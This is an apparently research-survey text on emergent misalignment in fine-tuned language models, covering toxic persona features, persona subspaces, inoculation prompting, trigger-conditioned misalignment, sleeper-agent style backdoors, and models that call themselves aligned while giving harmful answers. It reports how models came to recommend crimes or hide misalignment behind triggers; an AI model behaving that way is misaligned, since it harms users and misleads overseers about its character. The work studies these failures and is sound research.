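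Training on secure code didn't have this effect, so practice at coding can't explain it. Another control kept the flawed code and changed only the request, so that the user asked for it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model learned to write nearly the same text in both cases, so the habit of writing flawed code can't be what spread to other subjects. The examples differ in what they imply about the writer. A helpful teacher would supply vulnerable code for a lesson, but someone who adds it to a stranger's program without warning is careless or malicious.

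This control has not given the same result in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the same two datasets, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational one. Nadaf also calculated a more sensitive measure, how far the first training step shifts probability from aligned answers to misaligned ones. In line with the original finding, this shift was larger for the insecure version in 69% of 75 groups of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift that both versions produced.

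### Bad advice and bad rewards

Training on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI generated 6,000 requests in each of eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

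A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples as the ordinary version did. This suggests that the bad examples do more than weaken a model's training to refuse. Before fine-tuning, the version without safety training gave bad answers in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly malicious.

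Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. It became broadly misaligned too. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example of bad advice, so the model had probably learned what a bad adviser is like before this training. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy" or DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak.

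### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool, which Joad and colleagues applied to refusal, breaks activations down into simpler features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most.

Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on GPT-4o's pre-training text and measured which of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity increased most, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona.

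Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned versions examined from the aligned ones. It rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, which was too little to produce any misaligned answers on the test. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

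Their explanation is that pre-training gives a model many personas, including malicious ones. Training on bad answers strengthens a malicious persona because this makes those answers more probable, and the persona's other habits become stronger too. This is close to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is.

The new character varies with the training data. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm, and these were more active after training on obviously wrong advice, which also produced more absurd answers. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, whereas those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. "Toxic persona" therefore describes only one important component of what the models became.

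### Restoring the Assistant

A small amount of ordinary training reversed most of the effect. Wang and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned, this time on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

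On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model restored with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one restored with secure code. A model's general character can therefore recover while part of the narrow habit remains.

The recovery may also depend on the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines models that are misaligned only in certain contexts. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), its main finding is that later training on benign examples can hide the misalignment from general tests but leave it intact on prompts that resemble the bad training data. Good answers to questions about ruling the world would then be poor evidence of how the model will respond to a programming request.

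### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Wang and colleagues identified their features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any misalignment training. The model read the same text after two descriptions of the speaker, one dangerously reckless and the other cautious. Because the text was identical, differences in the activations reflect who the model took the speaker to be. Nadaf collected these differences in four fields, including code, and in each field found the four directions that captured most of them. The subspaces formed by these directions overlapped substantially across fields, by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

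To remove a subspace from activations h, let V be a matrix whose columns are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The operation is

h ← h − VVᵀh

Removing the persona subspace is like removing a single refusal direction, but with many directions. Nadaf removed the subspace at every step while fine-tuning the model on bad advice, so that the model could not use it as it learned. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model's activations without any fine-tuning.

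| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model, strongest coherent dose | 45.4% |
| Persona subspace removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% (26.7% without removal) |

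The weight gradient in the last row determines how each training step changes the parameters. Removing the subspace from it stops certain parameters from changing along those directions, but the network can still learn to activate the subspace through other changes. This is one plausible reason the intervention had almost no effect. The activation and gradient experiments also trained different sets of parameters, so each is comparable only with its own control.

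Adding the subspace gave the clearer result, because misalignment grew steadily with the amount added and a random direction of the same size produced none. The drop to 0.0% is harder to interpret, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give (its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0). The intervention may have stopped the model from learning to portray any bad character, rather than stopping narrow training from affecting its other behaviour. The random control is also slightly weak, because a random subspace may carry much less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace does.

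When the subspace is removed also matters. Removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only about 36% of the model's misaligned answers, so the model may have had other ways to express the new character. Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model's activations away from a persona direction during fine-tuning, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Nadaf's own results come from one model that had already been through post-training, so they can't show whether pre-training created the subspace.

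### Villains in the training text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in the kind of text that models learn from. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, which made 17 to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Comparable training on good advice made at most 0.42% of answers misaligned. In all four models, training on bad advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal and for being an assistant.

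About a fifth of the selected features could each cause misalignment on their own. The strongest, in Gemma 3, activates on attempts to turn the Assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" character. Steering with it made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning the same model. Steering with randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 of these features. The models' pre-training data isn't public, so they used an open collection of similar web text. The top documents included fan-site descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. The ranking shows what kind of writing activates the features, but not that this writing created them.

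Training on text about villains did not reliably produce misalignment. Vetter and colleagues lightly cleaned the most relevant human-written documents and paired each one with a suitable user request. The highest misalignment rate after training on these pairs was 4.6%, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini used the same documents as inspiration for new requests and replies, training on its text produced misalignment rates of up to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent.

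The subject matter still contributed, since synthetic replies inspired by the villain documents produced a rate of 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for those inspired by random documents at the same settings. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the Assistant's role, rather than creating a new one. A blog post by a cruel narrator doesn't present the Assistant as cruel, even with a question placed in front of it, whereas a reply in the Assistant's usual manner does. But GPT-4o-mini's text differs from the originals in both structure and phrasing, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

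### Why asking for the bad behaviour limits the damage

The security-course control suggests a way to prevent emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts of the bad training examples, then tested the models without it. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but broad misalignment was much lower. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%.

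Tan and colleagues hypothesise that the instruction provides another explanation for the malice. A bad answer that nobody asked for is evidence that the Assistant is a bad character, but if the prompt asked for it, the example reveals little about how the Assistant behaves otherwise.

An invented calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is helpful and 1% that it is malicious. Without a request for flawed code, the malicious character writes it half the time and the helpful one 1% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, and after two answers

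odds = (0.01 / 0.99) × 50 × 50 ≈ 25

This corresponds to a probability of 96%. If both characters are equally likely to write flawed code in response to a request, the multiplier is 1, and the probability of malice stays at 1% after any number of examples. Real training adjusts parameters in small steps and may not follow this rule exactly, but it should shift the probability in the same direction if models infer a character from examples.

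A simpler possibility is that the model just learns to misbehave whenever the special sentence is present, as it could with any fixed cue. Nadaf's test of the first training step provides some evidence against this. An inoculating instruction reduced the push towards misaligned answers, while a scrambled version of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. The instruction's meaning therefore seems to matter, although Nadaf did not continue training to see whether the final models differed.

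Inoculation doesn't stop a model from learning the bad character. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that led them to identify as Hitler, and inoculated them with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. After training, 90% of the models identified as Hitler when given the instruction, and none did without it. Close paraphrases of the instruction also had a strong effect. Inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2% when the models were tested without any instruction, but the rate rose to 13% under some other prompts.

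*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that most strongly revive the behaviour produce activations similar to those of the inoculating instruction. This similarity predicts revival better than similarity in wording does. The model seems to have learned to associate the bad character with a particular kind of situation. Inoculating at an earlier stage of training also works only partly. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), it reduced misalignment outside the training subject from 41% to 17%.

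### Explanations without personas

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the bad training data in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the centre led to more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is impressive because the prediction uses only the model as it was before fine-tuning. However, the figure makes the prediction look somewhat stronger than it is, because it comes from the layer with the strongest correlation and from scores averaged over groups of prompts, which smooths out differences between individual prompts.

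Across four models, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 after training on insecure code but −0.08 when a system prompt told the model to be evil. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. However, the models differed widely. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the correlation was about the same in both conditions (−0.65 and −0.66), while in Gemma 3 27B it was −0.84 after training and +0.69 under the evil prompt.

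They also showed that changing the form of the data but not its content, by rewriting medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The datasets did not all produce the same internal change. In Olmo, removing a direction taken from a model fine-tuned on insecure code raised the misalignment of a model fine-tuned on medical advice from 4.5% to 15.3%.

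These results are strong evidence against the idea that a single evil character takes over everywhere. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the model holds several possible characters and weighs them differently in each context, because such a model would also behave worst on prompts that resemble its bad examples. This explanation and a purely distance-based one make different predictions about the security-course control, where the code is the same and only the request differs. For the distance-based explanation to hold, the request would have to shift the training data away from the test questions, which researchers could measure.

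Drake and Eberstadt attribute another proposal to Giordani (2025), that fine-tuning erodes alignment and exposes the model's earlier, unaligned behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, because models that were initially better aligned deteriorated more (r = −0.60). But they acknowledge that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Erosion also doesn't easily explain why adding a persona subspace to an intact model produces malicious answers.

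Another possibility is that any strange training data disturbs a model. In the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material. The model gave misaligned responses in 5.9% of its coherent answers after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and in 4.5% after training on scatological themes. Rates of a few per cent after training on insecure code are therefore weak evidence that a model has acquired a malicious character. The much higher rates after training on bad advice are harder to attribute to oddness alone.

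### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters. They replaced the eight questions with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but among the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more affected (r = 0.67).

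Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size in eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, which they trained on 13 datasets. For each kind of bad behaviour, they measured how far fine-tuning moved its rate r towards the maximum:

Δ = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

Δ averaged 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.31 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B across eight behaviours and all the datasets. The two studies don't contradict each other outright, since Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 200 billion parameters and used many kinds of data besides code. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 may be due to Domingues and colleagues' fine-tuning method, which leaves parts of that model's unusual architecture unchanged, rather than to a firmer character.

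The choice of questions affects the result as much as the choice of model. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, averaged over the eight models, but Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Scoring also affects the result. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different threshold rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

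Researchers normally exclude incoherent answers when they measure misalignment, which can bias the result. In Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points after fine-tuning, so the misalignment score covers fewer answers, and these may not be representative. A loss of ability can also look like a change of character when a judge marks false answers as misaligned. Ministral, the most affected model, lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, which may explain part of its high misalignment score.

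Longer training increases emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment rose as the model fitted its training data more closely, largely regardless of the training schedule. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early prevented significant misalignment while retaining 93% of the narrow skill on average. They conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining. This finding is useful to developers but doesn't explain why the extra training produces malice rather than some other fault.

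### What persists after the training

The default persona's values did not persist. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples about one subject was enough to make GPT-4o recommend crimes to users who had not asked for such advice. However, about 80% of its answers were not misaligned, even on the eight questions chosen to show the effect. This looks more like a shift in the probabilities of several characters, with the old Assistant still the most common, than a simple replacement of one character with another.

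The range of available personas seems more durable. The features that produce misalignment exist before the bad training, and the Assistant's features remain usable after it. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature for the assistant role in the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. This evidence covers only a few features, so it doesn't show that a misaligned model can still play every character it could before.

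A misaligned model can also be trained back into the Assistant, possibly with fewer examples than it took to misalign it. GPT-4o recovered after about 140 good examples, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed no significant misalignment after eight training steps, or about 1,000 examples of insecure code. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ. The quick recovery could mean that post-training leaves a lasting tendency to return to the Assistant, or just that good answers are strong evidence for a character the model already knows well.

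Recovery doesn't remove the alternative character. Nadaf tried to erase the persona subspace by editing a model's parameters directly, then added the subspace back to the model's activations at increasing strengths. The edited model began to favour misaligned answers at the same strength as the unedited one.

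## Whether a fine-tuned change reaches every persona

Fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples can make a model's Assistant persona malicious, but the same model can also play other characters, such as a nurse or a pirate. If the training changed only the Assistant, the nurse should give the same advice as before. Worse advice from the nurse would mean the training changed something that many characters share.

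To learn whether a fine-tuned change reaches every persona, researchers have to test the fine-tuned model in many personas and compare it with the original. Very few have done so. Xiao and colleagues came close when they compared the role-play model CoSER-Llama-8B with the Llama model it came from. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) is the most direct test of harmful fine-tuning.

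### A hundred characters before and after training

Costa and Vicente repeated the earlier study of moral ratings, with the same 100 characters and 30 questions, on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. They tested three versions of each model: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned on secure code to show the effect of fine-tuning on harmless examples. On ordinary questions without a persona, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the models' alignment scores from 89–93 out of 100 to 42–68.

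The characters' ratings were far more extreme after training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a 44-item personality questionnaire.

| Measure | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Moral ratings of 0 or 5, GPT-4o (19% before) | 73% | 48% |
| Personality ratings of 1 or 5, GPT-4o (29.8% before) | 60.4% | 27.1% |
| Divergence from the original moral ratings, average | 2.03 bits | 0.57 bits |
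| Change in moral robustness, average of four models | −75% | −60% |
| Change in personality susceptibility, GPT-4o | +88% | +1% |

The divergence in the third row compares two distributions of ratings. If P(r) is the share of answers with rating r before training and Q(r) the share afterwards, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(r) log₂ [P(r) / Q(r)]

This measure is 0 if the two distributions are identical. The original models differed from one another by 0.19 bits on average, or about 0.25 without each model's comparison with itself, which is always 0. Fine-tuning on insecure code therefore changed the ratings about eight times as much as switching to a different model would.

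Susceptibility, the spread between the characters' average ratings, rose by 37 to 112% on the moral questionnaire. The characters moved further apart and lost their intermediate positions. For example, a traditionalist who used to rate authority 4 and a sceptic who rated it 2 might now rate it 5 and 0. Costa and Vicente interpret this as a coarser, more binary way of expressing a character. It differs from Xiao and colleagues' persona collapse, in which characters become more alike.

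The characters also became less consistent after harmful training. Robustness fell by 75%, which means the variation between repeated answers roughly quadrupled. Variation also grew about two and a half times after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning of any kind. But harmful training produced larger jumps. In GPT-4o, the ten ratings for the same character and question spanned at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 after secure code and none in the original model.

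General damage to the models could explain some of this, though none of the four lost a detectable amount of knowledge on a standard test. GPT-4o provides the cleanest evidence, because it still made no mistakes in 300 attempts to look up numbers in a table, and its answers to open questions remained coherent, scoring 95.8 out of 100. Qwen3's ratings are harder to interpret because its coherence fell from 98.8 to about 50 after either kind of training.

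Costa and Vicente left a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, out of the main analysis because both fine-tuned versions answered most open questions with code. Robustness fell by about 35% in both versions, and the insecure examples caused no additional loss. Gentler training of two Qwen models on bad medical, financial or sports advice also had a smaller effect, raising susceptibility by 4 to 16%. Several of these increases were small relative to their margins of error.

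### Coarser characters or a darker default

In these models, harmful training generally also changed the answers the model gave when assigned a character such as a tour guide or industrial designer. This suggests that the training did more than shift the Assistant towards villains learned from earlier training, which should have left the assigned characters' answers unchanged. The results are averages over all 100 characters, so a few characters may not have changed.

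The malicious character could also affect every role the model plays, in which case those roles should show less concern for harm and fairness. Costa and Vicente looked for a similar pattern in the default persona by having the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 play eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a cult lieutenant. The toxic characters rated care and fairness low, whereas the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated both highly and mostly raised their ratings of the other moral concerns as well.

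This is evidence against the simplest version of the darker default, but a manipulative character might also give respectable answers. The models could instead be agreeing with everything. The personality questionnaire can help check for this because some of its statements have opposite meanings. A model that strongly agrees both that it is talkative and that it is quiet is probably not describing any character.

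Activations provide a further comparison. Costa and Vicente gave the three versions of Qwen3 the descriptions of 1,000 characters and measured how many directions the resulting activations varied in. If λ(i) is the variance along direction i, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σ λ(i))² / Σ λ(i)²

The ratio is 4 when variance is equal along four directions and 1 when all of it lies along one. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and this drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap between the two trained versions was half a percentage point. Each version comes from a single training run, so a repeat could give a different gap.

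Moving every character the same distance in a malicious direction would not change this ratio, so a uniform shift cannot explain the drop. But a malicious influence that changed kind characters more than cruel ones would reduce the variance along one direction, which could lower the ratio without damaging the model's ability to represent characters.

Costa and Vicente propose separating the two explanations by training a model on harmful examples while also training it to answer questionnaires in character as it did before. If the Assistant still became malicious, that would show this can happen without the characters becoming less distinct. A simpler test would ask every character the usual open questions about money, boredom and power. If the change were confined to the Assistant, the nurse's answers would stay harmless. If it made every role more malicious, the nurse would become crueller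 and the villain would stay cruel. If it made the characters less distinct, the villain could also become kind when the role calls for cruelty. This test would measure what the characters advise people to do, which is closer to behaviour than a rating from 0 to 5.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

A model may still describe itself the same way after training has changed its behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of harmful examples: insecure code and bad advice on finance, medicine, extreme sports, law and security. They asked each model 350 questions on sensitive or dangerous subjects, ten times each, and had a judge model rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. In a separate test, they showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned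 AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which system it resembled more.

The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice gave at least one harmful answer (scored above 3) to 87–93% of the questions, and they chose the misaligned description 96–100% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, law and security gave harmful answers to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively, but chose the aligned description every time. The same split appeared with Llama 3.1 70B, which chose the misaligned description in 76–95% of trials after training on financial, medical or sports advice and in 1–14% after training on the other three.

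Even the three Qwen models that identified as aligned changed somewhat in how they described themselves. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A forced choice between two extreme descriptions does not show a shift of that size.

Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it was more likely to write. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. Each harmless answer had a harmful alternative and vice versa, so a model that always picked the harmless text would produce almost the same result. The test therefore mainly confirms that this model prefers to identify with harmless text, and doesn't clearly show that it fails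 to recognize its own answers.

Inside the models, the directions for harmful conduct and for self-assessed misalignment were nearly perpendicular. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that this allows a model's self-assessment to differ from its conduct. However, the directions were also nearly perpendicular in the models whose self-descriptions matched their conduct, so the angle alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

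A model's self-description can also change while its behavior stays nearly the same. In another experiment, Weckauff and colleagues trained models first on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, then on bad financial, medical or sports advice. These models' self-reported misalignment was higher than that of models trained only on the bad advice, but they gave harmful answers about as often.

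A model's claim to be aligned is therefore weak evidence of its character. The model can make that claim without examining its own behaviour, by repeating the kind of self-description it learned as the Assistant, and a deceptive character would make the same claim. Even an accurate confession may only be part of a role, because we would expect a malicious character to describe itself as malicious. These experiments also never assigned the model another persona, so they show that self-description survives some kinds of fine-tuning, but not whether it would survive role-play.

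### Characters trained on purpose

Developers also use fine-tuning to give the Assistant a particular character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a character holds up better than one set by a prompt. They tried 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

Training began with about ten first-person statements describing the character. A larger model answered questions in character, and the smaller model was trained to produce those answers rather than its own. The trained model then wrote 10,000 reflections on itself and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and was trained further on both.

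To test the result, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They then used a classifier to try to identify the persona from each reply. Models with only a prompted persona often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering worked well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The fully trained characters were the easiest to recognise on average.

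In another test, the original model answered a question, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The earlier answer could have pulled the trained model back to its old manner, but the classifier still recognised the trained character, with scores of 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect. Models trained without the self-written data scored 0.66 to 0.84.

These results are good evidence that the character is durable, but they don't show that it carries over to other personas. A model trained to be sarcastic may treat sarcasm as part of "your real identity", so it can follow the instruction and stay sarcastic. A stricter test would be to have the model play a solemn priest. If the priest were sarcastic too, the trait would have spread beyond the default persona.

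In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up on one subject showed the same trait on others, such as health and car maintenance, though evil carried over more weakly. These tests again changed the subject but not the persona.

Fine-tuning can also make an unwanted persona much harder to elicit, but repeated jailbreak attempts can still bring some personas back. *LLM Persona Unlearning* describes training five unwanted personas out of Llama 3.1 8B and then attacking the model with five successive jailbreaks per question. On a scale where 100 means complete suppression, the score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for the sycophantic persona and from 90.5 to 70.5 for the one that makes things up. After the attacks, the evil persona still scored 91.5 and the impolite one 100.

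Earlier training might have a deeper effect. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes adding a character's moral reflections to about a tenth of the pre-training documents of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Starting at the beginning of pre-training, rather than near the end, made the larger model 19 points better at avoiding misaligned choices in new dilemmas. Starting near the end was enough to make models resist jailbreaks. The benefits shrank if the later assistant training didn't match the character, which suggests that even these values belonged to one persona, and that post-training had to connect it to the Assistant.

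### What a trained character changes inside the model

A model can argue for a character's beliefs while its activations still represent them as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They used false statements that the characters would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones scored each statement on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

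Sturgeon and colleagues also put a false claim into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it was sure. In Llama, different kinds of training had very different effects.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Claim defended |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | +0.28 | 56% |

Simple training on a character's answers changed what the model said but had little effect on its truth score. The model often took back the claim while still speaking as the character. Maiya and colleagues' method made the model far more committed to the character's beliefs. Harmful fine-tuning raised the truth scores most.

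The rows aren't fully comparable, because they use different statements. The figure of +0.28 also comes from the two kinds of statement that moved most, denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of those responsible, while neutral statements hardly moved. Rotation of the probe's direction doesn't distinguish harmful training from deliberate character training. Harmful training rotated it to a cosine of about 0.58 with the original, which Sturgeon and colleagues take as a sign that such training reshapes the model's worldview, but character training rotated it further, to 0.40.

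A change in how a model represents truth could affect every character it plays, since the same network produces them all. Sturgeon and colleagues tested the harmfully trained models only as the Assistant. Researchers could also ask these models to play Darwin or a modern historian and measure the same statements again. If atrocity denials still scored as more true, the change would have reached beyond the Assistant.

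### Misalignment behind a trigger

Fine-tuning can also make the default persona malicious only in certain contexts. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The bad behaviour spread well beyond recipes, but only to conversations about the sea. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

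The format of a prompt can trigger the fine-tuned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary prompts. When the prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under the Python prompts was still 22.3%.

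Later training on good examples worked better than mixing. After a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code was trained further on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to the Python-style prompts only 0.41% of the time, though this was still ten times the rate under ordinary prompts. Some triggers are more persistent. According to Dubiński and colleagues' review, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to misbehave after a trigger, and the behaviour survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against attacks.

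A request for role-play can itself trigger a fine-tuned behavior, which complicates any test with many personas. In another version of their Hitler experiment, Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In nine of ten runs, the models almost never identified as Hitler without an instruction, but did so nearly every time with the original one. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led models to identify as Hitler.

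The phrase "You are roleplaying as" could itself bring out Hitler's traits in such a model. If an experimenter used it to introduce 100 personas, many might show those traits even if the training had not changed every character. Introducing the same personas in several ways, some without any mention of role-play, would show whether the change depends on the character or the wording.
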